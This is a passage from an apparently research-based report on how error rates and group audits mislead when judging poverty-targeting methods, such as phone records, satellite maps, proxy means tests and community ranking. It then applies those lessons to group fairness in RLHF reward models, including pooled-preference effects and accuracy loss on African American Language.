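An audit of phone owners would find no difference between the sexes, although the scores would reach poor men at twice the rate of poor women. A better model could not close this gap on its own. Even if it identified every poor woman who owned a phone, it would reach only 33 percent of poor women. The current model already reaches about that share of poor men, even though it misses more than half of those who own phones.

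The example probably overstates the gap in some respects. The ownership figures are one to two years older than the programme, and phone use was growing. Phone sharing is also common in Togo, 77 percent of rural households had at least one phone, and Novissi let several people register through the same phone if each had a SIM card and a voter ID. But sharing helped less than it might have, because a newly bought SIM has no history to score. About 27 percent of the SIM cards registered for the rural programme had made no calls and sent no texts in the months analysed.

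The figures could be higher or lower under other assumptions. Poor women may be less likely to own a phone than rural women in general, which would lower the 16 percent. Women who own phones may differ from other women in ways that make them easier or harder to identify as poor. A payment to a husband may also benefit his wife, though it leaves her with less say over the money.

### Afghanistan: the same error rate for opposite groups

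The treatment of people without phones made a large difference in a study of an Afghan anti-poverty programme. *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) tested whether phone records could identify households the programme had designated as ultra-poor. Villagers had first ranked one another by wealth, and officials had then checked the poorest against six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income. About 6 percent of households in the villages qualified.

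The researchers could match only 535 of the 2,814 surveyed households with complete data to phone records, partly because they had records from just one operator. Among these 535, phone records identified ultra-poor households almost as well as surveys did. On AUC, a scale where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, phone records scored 0.68, measured consumption 0.71 and an index of possessions 0.73. Combining all three raised the score to 0.78. The three methods missed the same ultra-poor households only slightly more often than expected by chance, so which of these households were missed depended largely on the data used.

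Among ultra-poor households, 72 percent owned a phone, compared with 88 percent of other households. To approximate a programme with records from every phone operator, the researchers added the surveyed households that had no phone and weighted the sample so that 84 percent of households owned a phone. They then ranked the households without phones either first, as if they were all ultra-poor, or last.

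| Households without phones | AUC | Exclusion error | Households that receive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 0.68 | 89% | Only those without phones |
| Ranked last | 0.51 | 88% | Only those with phones |

The last column follows from the size of the programme, which had places for about 5.5 percent of households, while 16 percent had no phone. If households without phones are ranked first, a lottery among them fills every place, and nobody is selected from phone records. If they are ranked last, none of them receives aid. The two rules therefore give aid to entirely different households, although the difference in the share of the ultra-poor they miss is well within the margin of error. Their AUCs differ because AUC averages over programmes of every size, most of them far larger than this one. Readers cannot tell from either measure which group the programme excludes.

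### Bangladesh: when missing phones matter less

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, included households without phones from the start. They studied a GiveDirectly programme in southern Bangladesh that aimed to pay the poorest 21 percent of households, and measured consumption in 5,006 households. Any household without a usable phone record was ranked last for payment.

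Phone scores identified 32 percent of the poor, and a proxy means test (PMT) identified 52 percent. Community meetings, in which residents ranked their neighbours, identified 26 percent, only a little better than the 21 percent expected from a lottery. The gap between the PMT and phone scores was 20 percentage points, wider than the 13 points in Togo, where the PMT identified 63 percent and phone scores 50 percent.

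The study area in Bangladesh was small and fairly uniform, which makes poor households harder to distinguish. The coverage gap was not the main problem, because only 4 percent of the surveyed households had no phone, and they were not poorer than the rest. They consumed $6.49 per person per day, adjusted for local prices, compared with $6.15 for households with phones. Missing data therefore do the most harm where the missing people are both numerous and poorer, as in Togo. A household-level comparison would still overlook a woman who has no phone of her own but lives with someone who does.

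The methods also favoured different people. Among households with the same consumption and otherwise similar characteristics, community meetings were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose one headed by a widow or widower. Neither the PMT nor phone scores favoured these households. The PMT favoured large households. Phone scores favoured households that made few calls and were less well known to their neighbours, so these scores may reach isolated people whom others overlook, as long as those people have a phone.

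The three methods ranked in broadly the same order across the groups the researchers compared, but phone scores were somewhat less accurate for households from religious and ethnic minorities than for other households. This is modest evidence that the Togolese finding on ethnicity may not hold everywhere.

Phone scores are cheaper than the PMT. Screening about 100,000 households in Bangladesh would cost an estimated $177,900 with the PMT and $46,600 with phone records, and the saving could go to recipients. Aiken and colleagues compared the two methods using a measure of welfare that values a small payment eight times as much when it goes to a household that consumes half as much. In Bangladesh, the PMT achieved 58.5 percent of the gain from perfect targeting, and phone scores achieved 45.1 percent. In Togo, where the budget was similar but the programme screened twice as many households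 at a higher cost per household, phone scores did slightly better than the PMT, achieving 68.1 percent compared with 65.7 percent.

That Togolese result leaves out the 2,000 households whose phones the researchers could not match, which were also missing from the fairness audit. If these households had been ranked last, as in Bangladesh, the phone scores would have missed more poor people and their 2.4-point lead could have disappeared. The general point about cost is sounder. When a programme has little money for each household it must screen, an expensive survey can use up much of what the poor would otherwise receive.

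### Telling town from country

Phone scores can have high national accuracy mainly because they separate towns from villages. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tests in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, measured by possessions, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The surveys in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire were national, while the Malawian survey covered only cities and the Afghan one only villages in a single province.

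In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the researchers could also test the scores separately for urban and rural people. The correlations between the scores and wealth fell to between 0.33 and 0.51 among urban people and between 0.32 and 0.37 among rural people. A correlation of 0.35 means the scores explain only about 12 percent of the variation in wealth. The national correlation is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy in a programme confined to poor villages, as rural Novissi was.

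Location accounts for much of the national accuracy of phone-based predictions. In the original Togo study, predictions from a model that used only the places where people made calls had a correlation of 0.42 with consumption, compared with 0.46 for the model that used all the phone data. Phone scores may therefore miss poor people in rich districts, much as a geographic rule would.

*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024), a study from Haiti that shares no authors with the Togo study, found an even sharper drop in rural areas. It predicted the wealth of 1,129 people from their phone records. The rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.37 in urban areas but 0.04 in rural areas, which made the rural scores practically useless. The rural sample had only 124 people, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Within the poorest third of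 the whole sample, the correlation was 0.06, so the scores barely distinguished the poorest people from those slightly better off.

The Haitian scores were also less accurate for women than for men, with rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40. This difference is in the opposite direction from the Togolese audit, but it is small enough that it could easily arise by chance in samples of 617 and 512. The Haitian evidence is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the use of phone scores within rural areas than to doubt the finding about women who own phones.

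GiveDirectly now recommends using phone records when recent PMT data are unavailable, especially in fast-moving or large crises. It says it is working with Malawi's government to fill gaps in the urban household registry this way when a PMT would be too slow or expensive. The World Bank also presents phone data as a complement to other methods.

### Satellite maps and the direction of the error

Satellite maps also tend to detect towns better than poverty. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) trained models on satellite images and survey data from ten countries. The rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth was between 0.71 and 0.83 for whole countries, but in every country it was substantially lower within urban areas, rural areas or both.

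In all ten countries, the models on average overestimated rural wealth and underestimated urban wealth. Urban areas are richer, so this is another case of shrinkage. An auditor who saw only these average errors would expect rural areas to lose aid in every country.

The researchers then simulated a programme that paid the poorest 20 percent of areas. In eight countries, rural areas did receive less than they would have with the survey data, by 1 to 5 percentage points, but in the Philippines and the United States they received 2 to 3 points more. Being urban is less closely tied to wealth in those two countries, and the models, which rely heavily on signs of buildings and roads, misclassified poor urban areas as rich. This error outweighed the effect of shrinkage, so the urban poor received less.

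The two errors need different corrections. Shifting the predictions so that urban and rural averages matched the survey often brought the allocation closer to the right one, but it always moved aid toward rural areas, which could make the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States. Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural areas, based on how many poor areas each contained in the training data, worked in all ten countries.

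Both corrections required reliable information on which areas were urban. When the researchers guessed this from the satellite images too, the corrections mostly stopped helping, probably because the guess added little information that the wealth prediction had not already used. Even with correct information, a separate cut-off changes only how many places each group receives, so the map is no better at finding the poorest rural villages.

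This matters for Novissi because the program first used a satellite map to choose cantons. Togo was not among the ten countries, but the map's estimates correlated at only 0.57 with cantons' average consumption in the national survey. That survey was too small to measure each canton precisely, so the map may be more accurate than the correlation suggests. Still, some of the poorest cantons may have been left off the list of 100, and the group audit of phone scores did not test for that.

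### Models that age

Phone habits change faster than the roofs seen in satellite images. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues tested what would have happened if the government had used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old. The share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, or 5 to 7 percentage points. This loss was nearly as large as the gain from using phone scores instead of geographic rules. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21 percent had not been on the network in 2019, so their owners would have had no score.

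Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues report a 15 to 30 percent loss of accuracy over two years in Haiti, and suggest that changes in people's wealth ranking, changed habits during the pandemic and the spread of internet calling could all have contributed. It is unclear from their results how much of the loss came from the model's age. For the 505 people they could follow, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37 when they applied the 2018 model to the later data. But a new model trained on the later data did worse, at 0.32. Wealth may have become harder to predict from phone records, in which case retraining would not restore the lost accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 model's training data included the same people.

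The mix of people who remain in the data also changes as the data age. In Haiti, households headed by men and by richer or better educated people were more likely to stay reachable and matched to their phone records. An audit that followed the same phone numbers over time would gradually lose poorer households and those headed by women.

Phone scores are even worse at detecting short-term changes, including those caused by the cash itself. Aiken (2024), in *Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data*, compared phone-based estimates with survey answers in a randomized trial of the rural Novissi payments. The surveys showed that the payments had improved recipients' food security and mental health, but the phone-based estimates did not detect these gains. This may be because phone data predict both outcomes poorly. In the four-country study, correlations between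 phone-based predictions and survey measures were at most 0.17 for food security and 0.23 for mental health. A government that monitored Novissi through phone scores alone could have concluded that the payments had no effect.

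## Programmes in operation: whether error rates foretold who was helped

Simulations only select households, but real programmes also pay them, so researchers can compare the effects of the payments with what they would expect from the error rates. The best-known comparison of this kind found that error rates were a poor guide to those effects.

### China's Di Bao programme

Di Bao, China's main urban anti-poverty programme, pays cash to poor households under eligibility criteria set by local governments. In *How relevant is targeting to the success of an antipoverty program?*, Ravallion (2007) used an unusually large household data set to estimate how much the programme reduced poverty, both overall and place by place. He found standard measures of targeting "uninformative, or even deceptive" about the programme's effect on poverty and about how much it reduced poverty for the money spent.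 The 2009 journal version reached the same conclusion and advised governments to measure what happens to poor people directly. Brown and colleagues read the Chinese results, like their own, as favouring exclusion error over inclusion error as a measure of targeting.

Doan and Howes (2012), in *Revisiting the relationship between targeting and program performance*, found this surprising because economic theory did not predict it and other empirical work contradicted it. They suggested that it came from comparing provinces with different income distributions. In an invented example of how that could happen, two provinces have 1,000 households each, and each pays the same transfer to 100 of them.

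| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households | 50 | 300 |
| Poor households paid | 40 | 80 |
| Exclusion error | 20% | 73% |
| Inclusion error | 60% | 20% |

Province A has a far lower exclusion error than province B, but province B gets twice as large a share of its budget to poor people. If province B adopts a worse formula, which finds 60 poor households instead of 80, its exclusion error rises to 80 percent, its inclusion error rises to 40 percent, and less money reaches the poor. Within one province, then, value for money falls as the error rates rise.

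Doan and Howes used simulations to test the argument. When they compared programmes across different income distributions, targeting and poverty reduction were sometimes only weakly related and sometimes negatively related, even for the same programme. When they compared programmes on the same distribution, better targeting correlated strongly with greater cost-effectiveness. It was less reliably linked to the total effect on poverty, because that link depended on which errors changed. They also considered a government that chooses a programme for one population based on its targeting performance in others. The correlation was weaker in this case, though some targeting measures still did well.

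Ravallion's warning therefore holds for rankings of provinces or countries by error rate. It is much weaker when a government chooses between two formulas for the same population, which is the more common decision. But the reply is based on simulations, so it can't show whether the relationship still holds once officials run the programme and people respond to it.

*Geographic inequity in a decentralized anti-poverty program*, another paper by Ravallion on Di Bao, finds that local criteria, which are supposed to use local knowledge, also treated equally poor people differently depending on where they lived. These inequities could be large enough to make the programme worse at reaching the poor nationally.

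Comparing programmes also gives little guidance on which method to use. Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott (2002), in *Targeting Outcomes Redux*, collected results from 111 anti-poverty programmes in 47 countries. The median programme gave its target group 25 percent more than an equal payment to everyone would have, but in more than a quarter of programmes the target group got less than that equal payment. Differences between targeting methods explained only 20 percent of the variation in results. The rest was variation among programmes that used the same method, and Coady and colleagues attribute much of it to how well governments carried the method out. Governments also choose methods to suit their circumstances. For example, community selection is more common where the state is weak, and a PMT would probably have done badly there too. Researchers have to assign methods at random to separate the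 effect of the method from the effect of the setting.

### Three ways to choose in Indonesia

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, did this with Indonesia's statistics bureau in 640 neighbourhoods, with an average of 54 households each. Every neighbourhood had a set number of places, on average about 30 percent of its households, and each selected household received a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. A lottery decided which of three methods filled the places:

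- In 209 neighbourhoods, officials visited every household and applied a PMT with 49 indicators. The formulas, one for each district, explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption on average.
- In 214 neighbourhoods, residents ranked everyone at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, drew name cards in random order and asked where each household belonged between "poorest" and "most well-off".
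- In 217 neighbourhoods, residents did the same ranking, but officials then applied the PMT to the households at the bottom, checking one and a half times as many as there were places.

Interviewers had recorded households' consumption beforehand, without mentioning the programme. The table splits both the poor, who lived on less than $2 a day at local prices, and everyone else into halves. The figures for the community and hybrid methods are the PMT rate plus each method's estimated difference from it.

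| Group | Error | PMT | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | Left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Near poor | Left out | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Middle income | Paid | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Rich | Paid | 13% | 16% | 15% |
| All households | Either error | 30% | 33% | 33% |

The middle-income and rich rows show the share of each group that received money. Inclusion error, defined here as the share of recipients who were not poor, was about 41 percent under the PMT and about 47 percent under the community method.

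The PMT made fewer errors overall, but most of its advantage came from households near the poverty line. Of the four income groups, only the middle-income group shows a difference clearly larger than chance would produce. Among the very poor, the community method did at least as well as the PMT.

A payment of $3 was too small to change anyone's poverty status, so Alatas and colleagues simulated a monthly transfer of about $10, as in Indonesia's national programme. The PMT would have reduced the share of people below the $2 line from 33.9 to 31.5 percent, and the community method to 32.0 percent. The community method would have done slightly better against the lower line that defined the very poor, reducing the share below it from 15.6 to 13.7 percent, compared with 14.0 percent under the PMT. None of these differences was statistically significant. A 10 percent increase in the error rate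 was therefore a poor predictor of how much poverty would remain.

### Similar error rates, different people

The methods differed in whom they favoured. Alatas and colleagues compared how each method ranked households with the same consumption, where a lower rank made a payment more likely. Only the community meetings ranked households headed by widows lower than otherwise similar households, by 11 percentiles. Only the proxy means test (PMT) ranked households with a disabled member lower, by 8 percentiles. The PMT also gave much more weight than the meetings did to the share of children in a household. Residents regarded large families as better off than their consumption per person suggested, presumably because people who live together share costs.

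A widow in one of these neighbourhoods would thus have been more likely to get help if a meeting chose the recipients, and a family with a disabled member if the formula did. An auditor could not have learned this from the overall error rates of 30 and 33 percent alone.

The researchers thought local leaders might steer money to their own families, so they restricted half the meetings to a few people chosen by the neighbourhood head, including village leaders and teachers. Error rates were the same as in open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money under the community method than under the PMT. Ethnic minorities did not lose out either. The meetings ranked them about 5 places poorer than other households with the same consumption. However, the $3 payment may have been too small to fight over, and Alatas and colleagues note that people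 might learn to manipulate the process over time.

Tiredness may have made the rankings less accurate than favouritism did. The cards came up in random order, so a household's position in the pile was unrelated to its wealth. In the community neighbourhoods, the last household ranked was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first, though this estimate just misses conventional statistical significance. Better-off households were more likely to be listed by mistake if they were ranked late in the meeting.

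All these error rates use consumption as the measure of who is poor, but residents' own views did not entirely match it. Before the programme, interviewers asked people in private to rank their neighbours and rate their own standard of living. The table shows how closely each method's ranking matched these views, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure of living standards | PMT | Community | Hybrid |
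|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The PMT is the most accurate method by the first measure and the least accurate by the other two. Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents mostly had a different idea of poverty, one that gives more weight to whether a household can earn a living. They doubt that residents were just ignorant of what their neighbours consume, because the residents' rankings contained information about consumption that was missing from all the PMT's variables combined. If the residents' idea of poverty is the better target, some of the community method's "errors" are faults in the label.

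Residents were also happier with the community method. About 94 percent of neighbourhood heads considered it an appropriate way to choose recipients, compared with about 57 percent for the PMT. The hybrid was less popular than the community method and no more accurate, and Alatas and colleagues saw no reason to use it in that form.

### Niger, where most people were poor

Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar experiment with larger payments. Niger's national programme paid households about $20 a month for two years. The researchers randomly assigned 318 villages to a PMT, to a formula that predicted food insecurity, or to community selection. Villages using community selection each formed three committees of five people (leaders, women who were not leaders, and a mixed group of non-leaders). Each committee ranked households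 separately, and the programme averaged the rankings.

In these villages, 85 percent of households were below the national poverty line, and the budget covered about 43 percent of households, so even a perfect method would have missed 49 percent of the poor.

Ninety-three percent of the households the PMT selected were poor, compared with 88 percent for the food formula and 85 percent for the committees, which is the same share a lottery would have achieved. PMT recipients consumed about 13 percent less per person than those the committees chose, but the groups did not differ consistently in food security, possessions, livestock or income. Two results differed from Indonesia's. The PMT matched neighbours' opinions about who was poor nearly as well as the committees did, and people who received nothing preferred both formulas to the committees.

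Their distrust had some basis. After accounting for living standards, members of the mixed committee were 20 percentage points more likely than other households to be on their own committee's list of recipients, and members of the leaders' committee were 14 points more likely to be on theirs. The women's committee showed no significant bias. Averaging the three rankings reduced the advantage to 8 points. Individual committees were also more likely to miss poor households that few people in the village knew, but the combined ranking removed this disadvantage. The PMT was somewhat more likely than the committees to leave out poor households that had recently suffered more droughts, illnesses or other shocks, because it relies on characteristics such as the type of roof, which do not change after a bad harvest.

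Premand and Schnitzer then measured what happened to recipients, which few studies of targeting have done. They interviewed households three to five months after payments began and compared the changes since the first survey. Recipients chosen by the PMT had larger gains in food security than those chosen by the committees, and larger gains in food stocks than either of the other groups. They found no difference in hunger or in conflict between households. The 2021 journal version also reports larger effects on some outcomes for the PMT than for community selection.

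This gives Doan and Howes some support, because the methods were tested on similar populations and the one that was best at finding low consumption also produced larger gains on two of the four outcomes. But the food security result was only marginally significant, and the comparison of recipients was not itself randomized, because each method had selected a different kind of household. Those chosen by the PMT started with somewhat smaller food stocks, so part of their gain may have been a recovery that would have happened without the cash. The researchers looked for similar differences among households that received nothing and found none, which makes that explanation less likely.

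Food-insecure people made up 15 percent of recipients with the PMT and 14 percent with the committees. A government that had looked only at food security before the programme would therefore have expected the methods to perform equally well on it. A method's accuracy in finding people with a problem does not necessarily predict how much the money will reduce that problem.

### When people learn that the score counts

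The formula was new to the people it scored in both experiments, but officials in Colombia had years to learn how theirs worked. The country's proxy means test, known as SISBEN, gave urban families a score from 0 to 100, and those at 47 or below qualified for subsidized health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed the families and processed their answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

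At first, mayors seem to have exploited the interviews, which many residents believed were enough to qualify them. Many municipalities conducted more interviews around elections. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials learned the scoring formula. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47, with many more families at or just below the line than just above it. In some places, an unusual number of families had given nearly identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 percent scored below the line, and 91 percent had been interviewed after 1997.

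The final score usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheating must have changed the answers rather than the score. A family could have lied, or an interviewer or clerk could have altered the form. The pattern across municipalities suggests that politicians were involved. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and it appears to have been smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organizations.

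National household surveys from the same period collected the information needed to calculate the score, but respondents gained nothing by answering falsely, and the distribution of scores was smooth. A government that tested its formula on survey data, as governments normally do, would therefore have missed the manipulation and overestimated the formula's accuracy in use.

In Georgia, households manipulated their own scores. A family can ask for a new interview a year after its first, and benefits drop sharply at a score of 65,000. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) found that about 10 percent of families just below that line asked for another interview, compared with about 30 percent just above it. First scores were spread smoothly across the line, but final scores bunched below it, where benefits are higher.

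The families who responded to the line in this way were disproportionately rural. Compared with other households with similar scores, they were slightly poorer, but 24 percent more likely to own livestock and 59 percent more likely to own a car or tractor. At the second interview, fewer of them reported animals, but their reports of land and the quality of their homes didn't change. Families can sell or move animals before an inspector arrives more easily than they can hide a house. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate the cost at no less than 25 percent of the programme's initial spending on the households they studied.

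The study measures manipulation by requests for a new interview, but some of those requests must have been honest, because a family that has just missed out has good reason to correct a real mistake. The families who made them were slightly poorer than families with similar scores, so some of the apparent cheating may have offset errors in the formula.

### Who can adapt

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Social Protection in the Developing World*, offer a simple model of misreporting. A household reports its income, and its benefit rises by t for each unit by which the government lowers its estimate of that income. The government's estimate gives the household's own report a weight of α. Understating income by s therefore gains the household αts. It also has a cost of (a/2)s², which could be guilt, effort or a bribe, and a is larger for people who find lying harder. The household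 does best when one more unit of understatement costs as much as it gains, which happens at

s = αt / a

If a is the same for everyone, all households understate their income by the same amount. The government can work out that amount and correct for it, so its targeting is as good as if everyone had told the truth. Banerjee and colleagues caution that this assumption may not be fully realistic.

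The correction fails when some people find misreporting easier than others. Suppose α is 1 and t is 0.5. A household with an a of 0.05 understates its income by 10, and one with an a of 0.025 understates it by 20. If the two are equally poor, the second looks poorer by 10, and the government can't remove the gap unless it knows which household is which. This is a form of label bias, but it appears after the government has tested the formula.

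In Georgia, people whose wealth could be moved had the advantage. In Colombia, it probably went to people in towns where the mayor needed votes, and in Niger, committee members had an advantage. None of these is a measure of need. Families without such an advantage lost most directly where places were limited, as in Niger. Under Colombia's fixed line, a false score raised the programme's cost but did not automatically take away someone else's insurance.

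Grosh and Baker's simulation of misreporting could not have revealed this, because it assumed that a random quarter of households misreported, so no group had an advantage. In that simulation, misreporting barely changed exclusion error.

### Protests, complaints and missed households

A public dispute led to the experiment in Indonesia. In 2005 the government began paying about $10 a month to 19.2 million households through a programme called BLT. Officials asked neighbourhood leaders who might qualify, then applied a PMT to the households on the list. According to World Bank estimates cited by Alatas and colleagues, 45 percent of the money went to households that were not poor, and 47 percent of the poor received nothing. These figures are close to what survey simulations predict for a programme of that size.

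The public reaction was harder to foresee, since an error rate of 47 percent doesn't show whether the people who have to deliver a programme will refuse to do so. People protested about the lists, some village leaders resigned rather than defend them, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. The statistics bureau responded by helping to design the experiment, and public acceptance was one of the two things it was designed to test.

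Complaints, however, are a poor way to count errors. In the Indonesian experiment, an average neighbourhood had about 19 poor households, and the PMT missed about 10 of them, but the complaint box in a PMT neighbourhood held an average of only 1.7 complaints. The average was 0.6 in neighbourhoods that used the community method, although that method missed slightly more poor households when poverty was measured by consumption. A government that judged the two methods by complaints would have concluded that the community method had removed most of the errors.

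In Niger, the lack of objections was even more misleading. After each selection, the programme presented its list to the village for correction, and villagers approved more than 99 percent of the households on it. Premand and Schnitzer report that people tended to avoid disagreeing in public. In later interviews, 44 percent of respondents did not report that any poor household had been left out, although the budget made this unavoidable in almost every village.

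Individual cases are most useful for finding causes. The older Peruvians who lost support because of their relatives' income would not have counted as errors in a survey simulation. Only reports about particular people revealed that rule. Peru's new channel for reporting errors may reveal more such cases, but only from people who know it exists and are willing to use it. Many of Togo's poor never got as far as applying, and people in that position may not know they have anything to report.

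## Reward models tested group by group

When an aid programme makes errors, the people affected are the households it scores. For a reward model, "group" can refer to three different sets of people:

- the people whose preferences the model learns, such as older and younger raters
- the people whose language it scores, such as speakers of a dialect
- the people an answer is about, such as the patient in a medical question

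Testing for one kind of group reveals little about the others. A reward model could predict Black and white raters' choices equally well and still give lower scores to text in a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, or higher scores to answers that repeat a stereotype about them. The word "fairness" is also ambiguous. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it mainly for an even spread of rewards across types of data, such as comparisons about helpfulness and about harmlessness.

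### One score for people who disagree

Suppose that 70 percent of raters prefer answer A to a question and 30 percent prefer answer B. The developer pools their choices without recording who made them. The formula that turns a gap between scores into a probability, known as the Bradley-Terry model, fits these choices best when A has a 70 percent chance of winning:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

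The model ranks A above B, so its pairwise accuracy is 70 percent overall, 100 percent for the majority and 0 percent for the minority. Collecting more choices from the same population would give a more precise estimate of the 0.85 reward gap but would not help the minority. The model is also calibrated, because it predicts that A will win 70 percent of the time and A does. If the test data recorded only the majority's choice for each pair, measured accuracy would be 100 percent.

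Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need it.

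This happens partly because a comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much the choice mattered. Suppose 80 percent of customers have high incomes and gain 1 unit each from the other content, while the remaining 20 percent have low incomes and gain 10 units each from the grant information. Showing everyone the grant information would give an average gain of 2 units, against 0.8 for the other content. The pooled reward model would still score the other content higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. Exclusion rates likewise don't measure how poor each missed household is.

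With more than two answers, the result can also depend on which answers raters compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70 percent, so the model scores B highest even though most raters prefer A. If the developer removes C, which no rater ranked first, A scores highest and the majority gets its favourite answer instead of the minority.

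The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score that can vary freely for each answer. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and have to generalize, so they will follow the rule only roughly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that standard training methods still often assume that all raters have the same preferences.

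Whether it is unjust for the minority to get zero depends on the raters' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several. If raters only extend the developer's own judgement, complaints that they don't represent the public are misplaced, and the 30 percent may have misapplied the instructions. If raters have authority to decide on the public's behalf, representation contributes to fairness much more directly. But even a perfectly representative pool would produce the same result if the public were split 70/30.

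### Whether groups of raters disagree

A pooled model harms a demographic group only if the group's members tend to want different answers from other people, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios. Groups differed little in how often they chose actions that showed a given trait, such as assertiveness. These rates are averages, so two groups could still choose the assertive action equally often but in different scenarios.

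*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked at individual cases and inferred the rules that groups of raters seemed to follow when judging whether an answer was safe. Rules unique to one group applied mostly to cases where that group's ratings diverged from others'. Groups differed, for example, on whether a model should gently redirect a user who brings up misinformation or refuse outright. Some unique rules, though, led to the same judgements that other groups reached by different rules.

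Some apparent gaps between groups come from differences in the number of raters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested how well language models predict the ratings that different groups give. Five people's ratings of an item usually spread over several points on the scale, but a single person's rating is one point, which a prediction either matches or misses. A group with fewer raters per item can therefore seem harder to predict. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each item, the gaps for models without instruction training shrank substantially, and a few reversed direction. For instruction-trained models, the gaps by race also shrank but kept their direction in every model. The study tested language models acting as judges, but an audit of a reward model would face the same problem if it had five white raters and one Black rater per item.

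### Whose opinions the scores match

Reward models can also be compared with opinion surveys, which record far more about the people who answer them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American surveys, which covered 60 demographic groups. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared them with the percentage of each group that chose each answer. An alignment of 1 means the two sets of percentages match perfectly. A second data set, PRISM, came from people around the world who had rated conversations with chatbots.

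Alignment varied more between models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But on the American surveys, the order of groups from best to worst matched was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The correlation was highest for groups defined by income (0.91) and lowest for groups defined by citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably bring it closer to that group's opinions.

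One problem with this measure is that it depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their order. Suppose one group splits evenly between two answers and another splits 80 to 20. The table shows how closely two reward models that both prefer the first answer match each group.

| Lead of the first answer | Implied split | Alignment with the 50/50 group | Alignment with the 80/20 group |
|---|---|---|---|
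| 0.1 points | 52 to 48 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 3 points | 95 to 5 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

Best-of-n would pick the same answer with either model, but the two models seem to represent different groups. A model with small gaps between its scores will seem closest to the groups whose members disagree most with each other. This could explain some of the ranking by education if less educated respondents' answers were more evenly spread.

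The surveys also measure what people believe, which may differ from what they want a chatbot to tell them. Someone with firm views on gun control may still prefer an answer that explains both sides. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a pattern shared across reward models than of how well those models serve Southerners. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and the seven models are old by current standards.

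### The same answer in another dialect

Dialect tests can measure a reward model's accuracy directly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. They used grammar and pronunciation rules to translate the prompts and both answers from mainstream American English into African American Language, then checked whether 17 reward models still chose the better answer.

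Every model became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and by 1 to 7 points individually. The loss was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. Some of the new errors concerned safety. For a request for a partner's phone PIN, one model correctly gave a refusal the higher score. When the request omitted "is", as speakers of the dialect often do, the model gave the higher score to an answer that disclosed a PIN.

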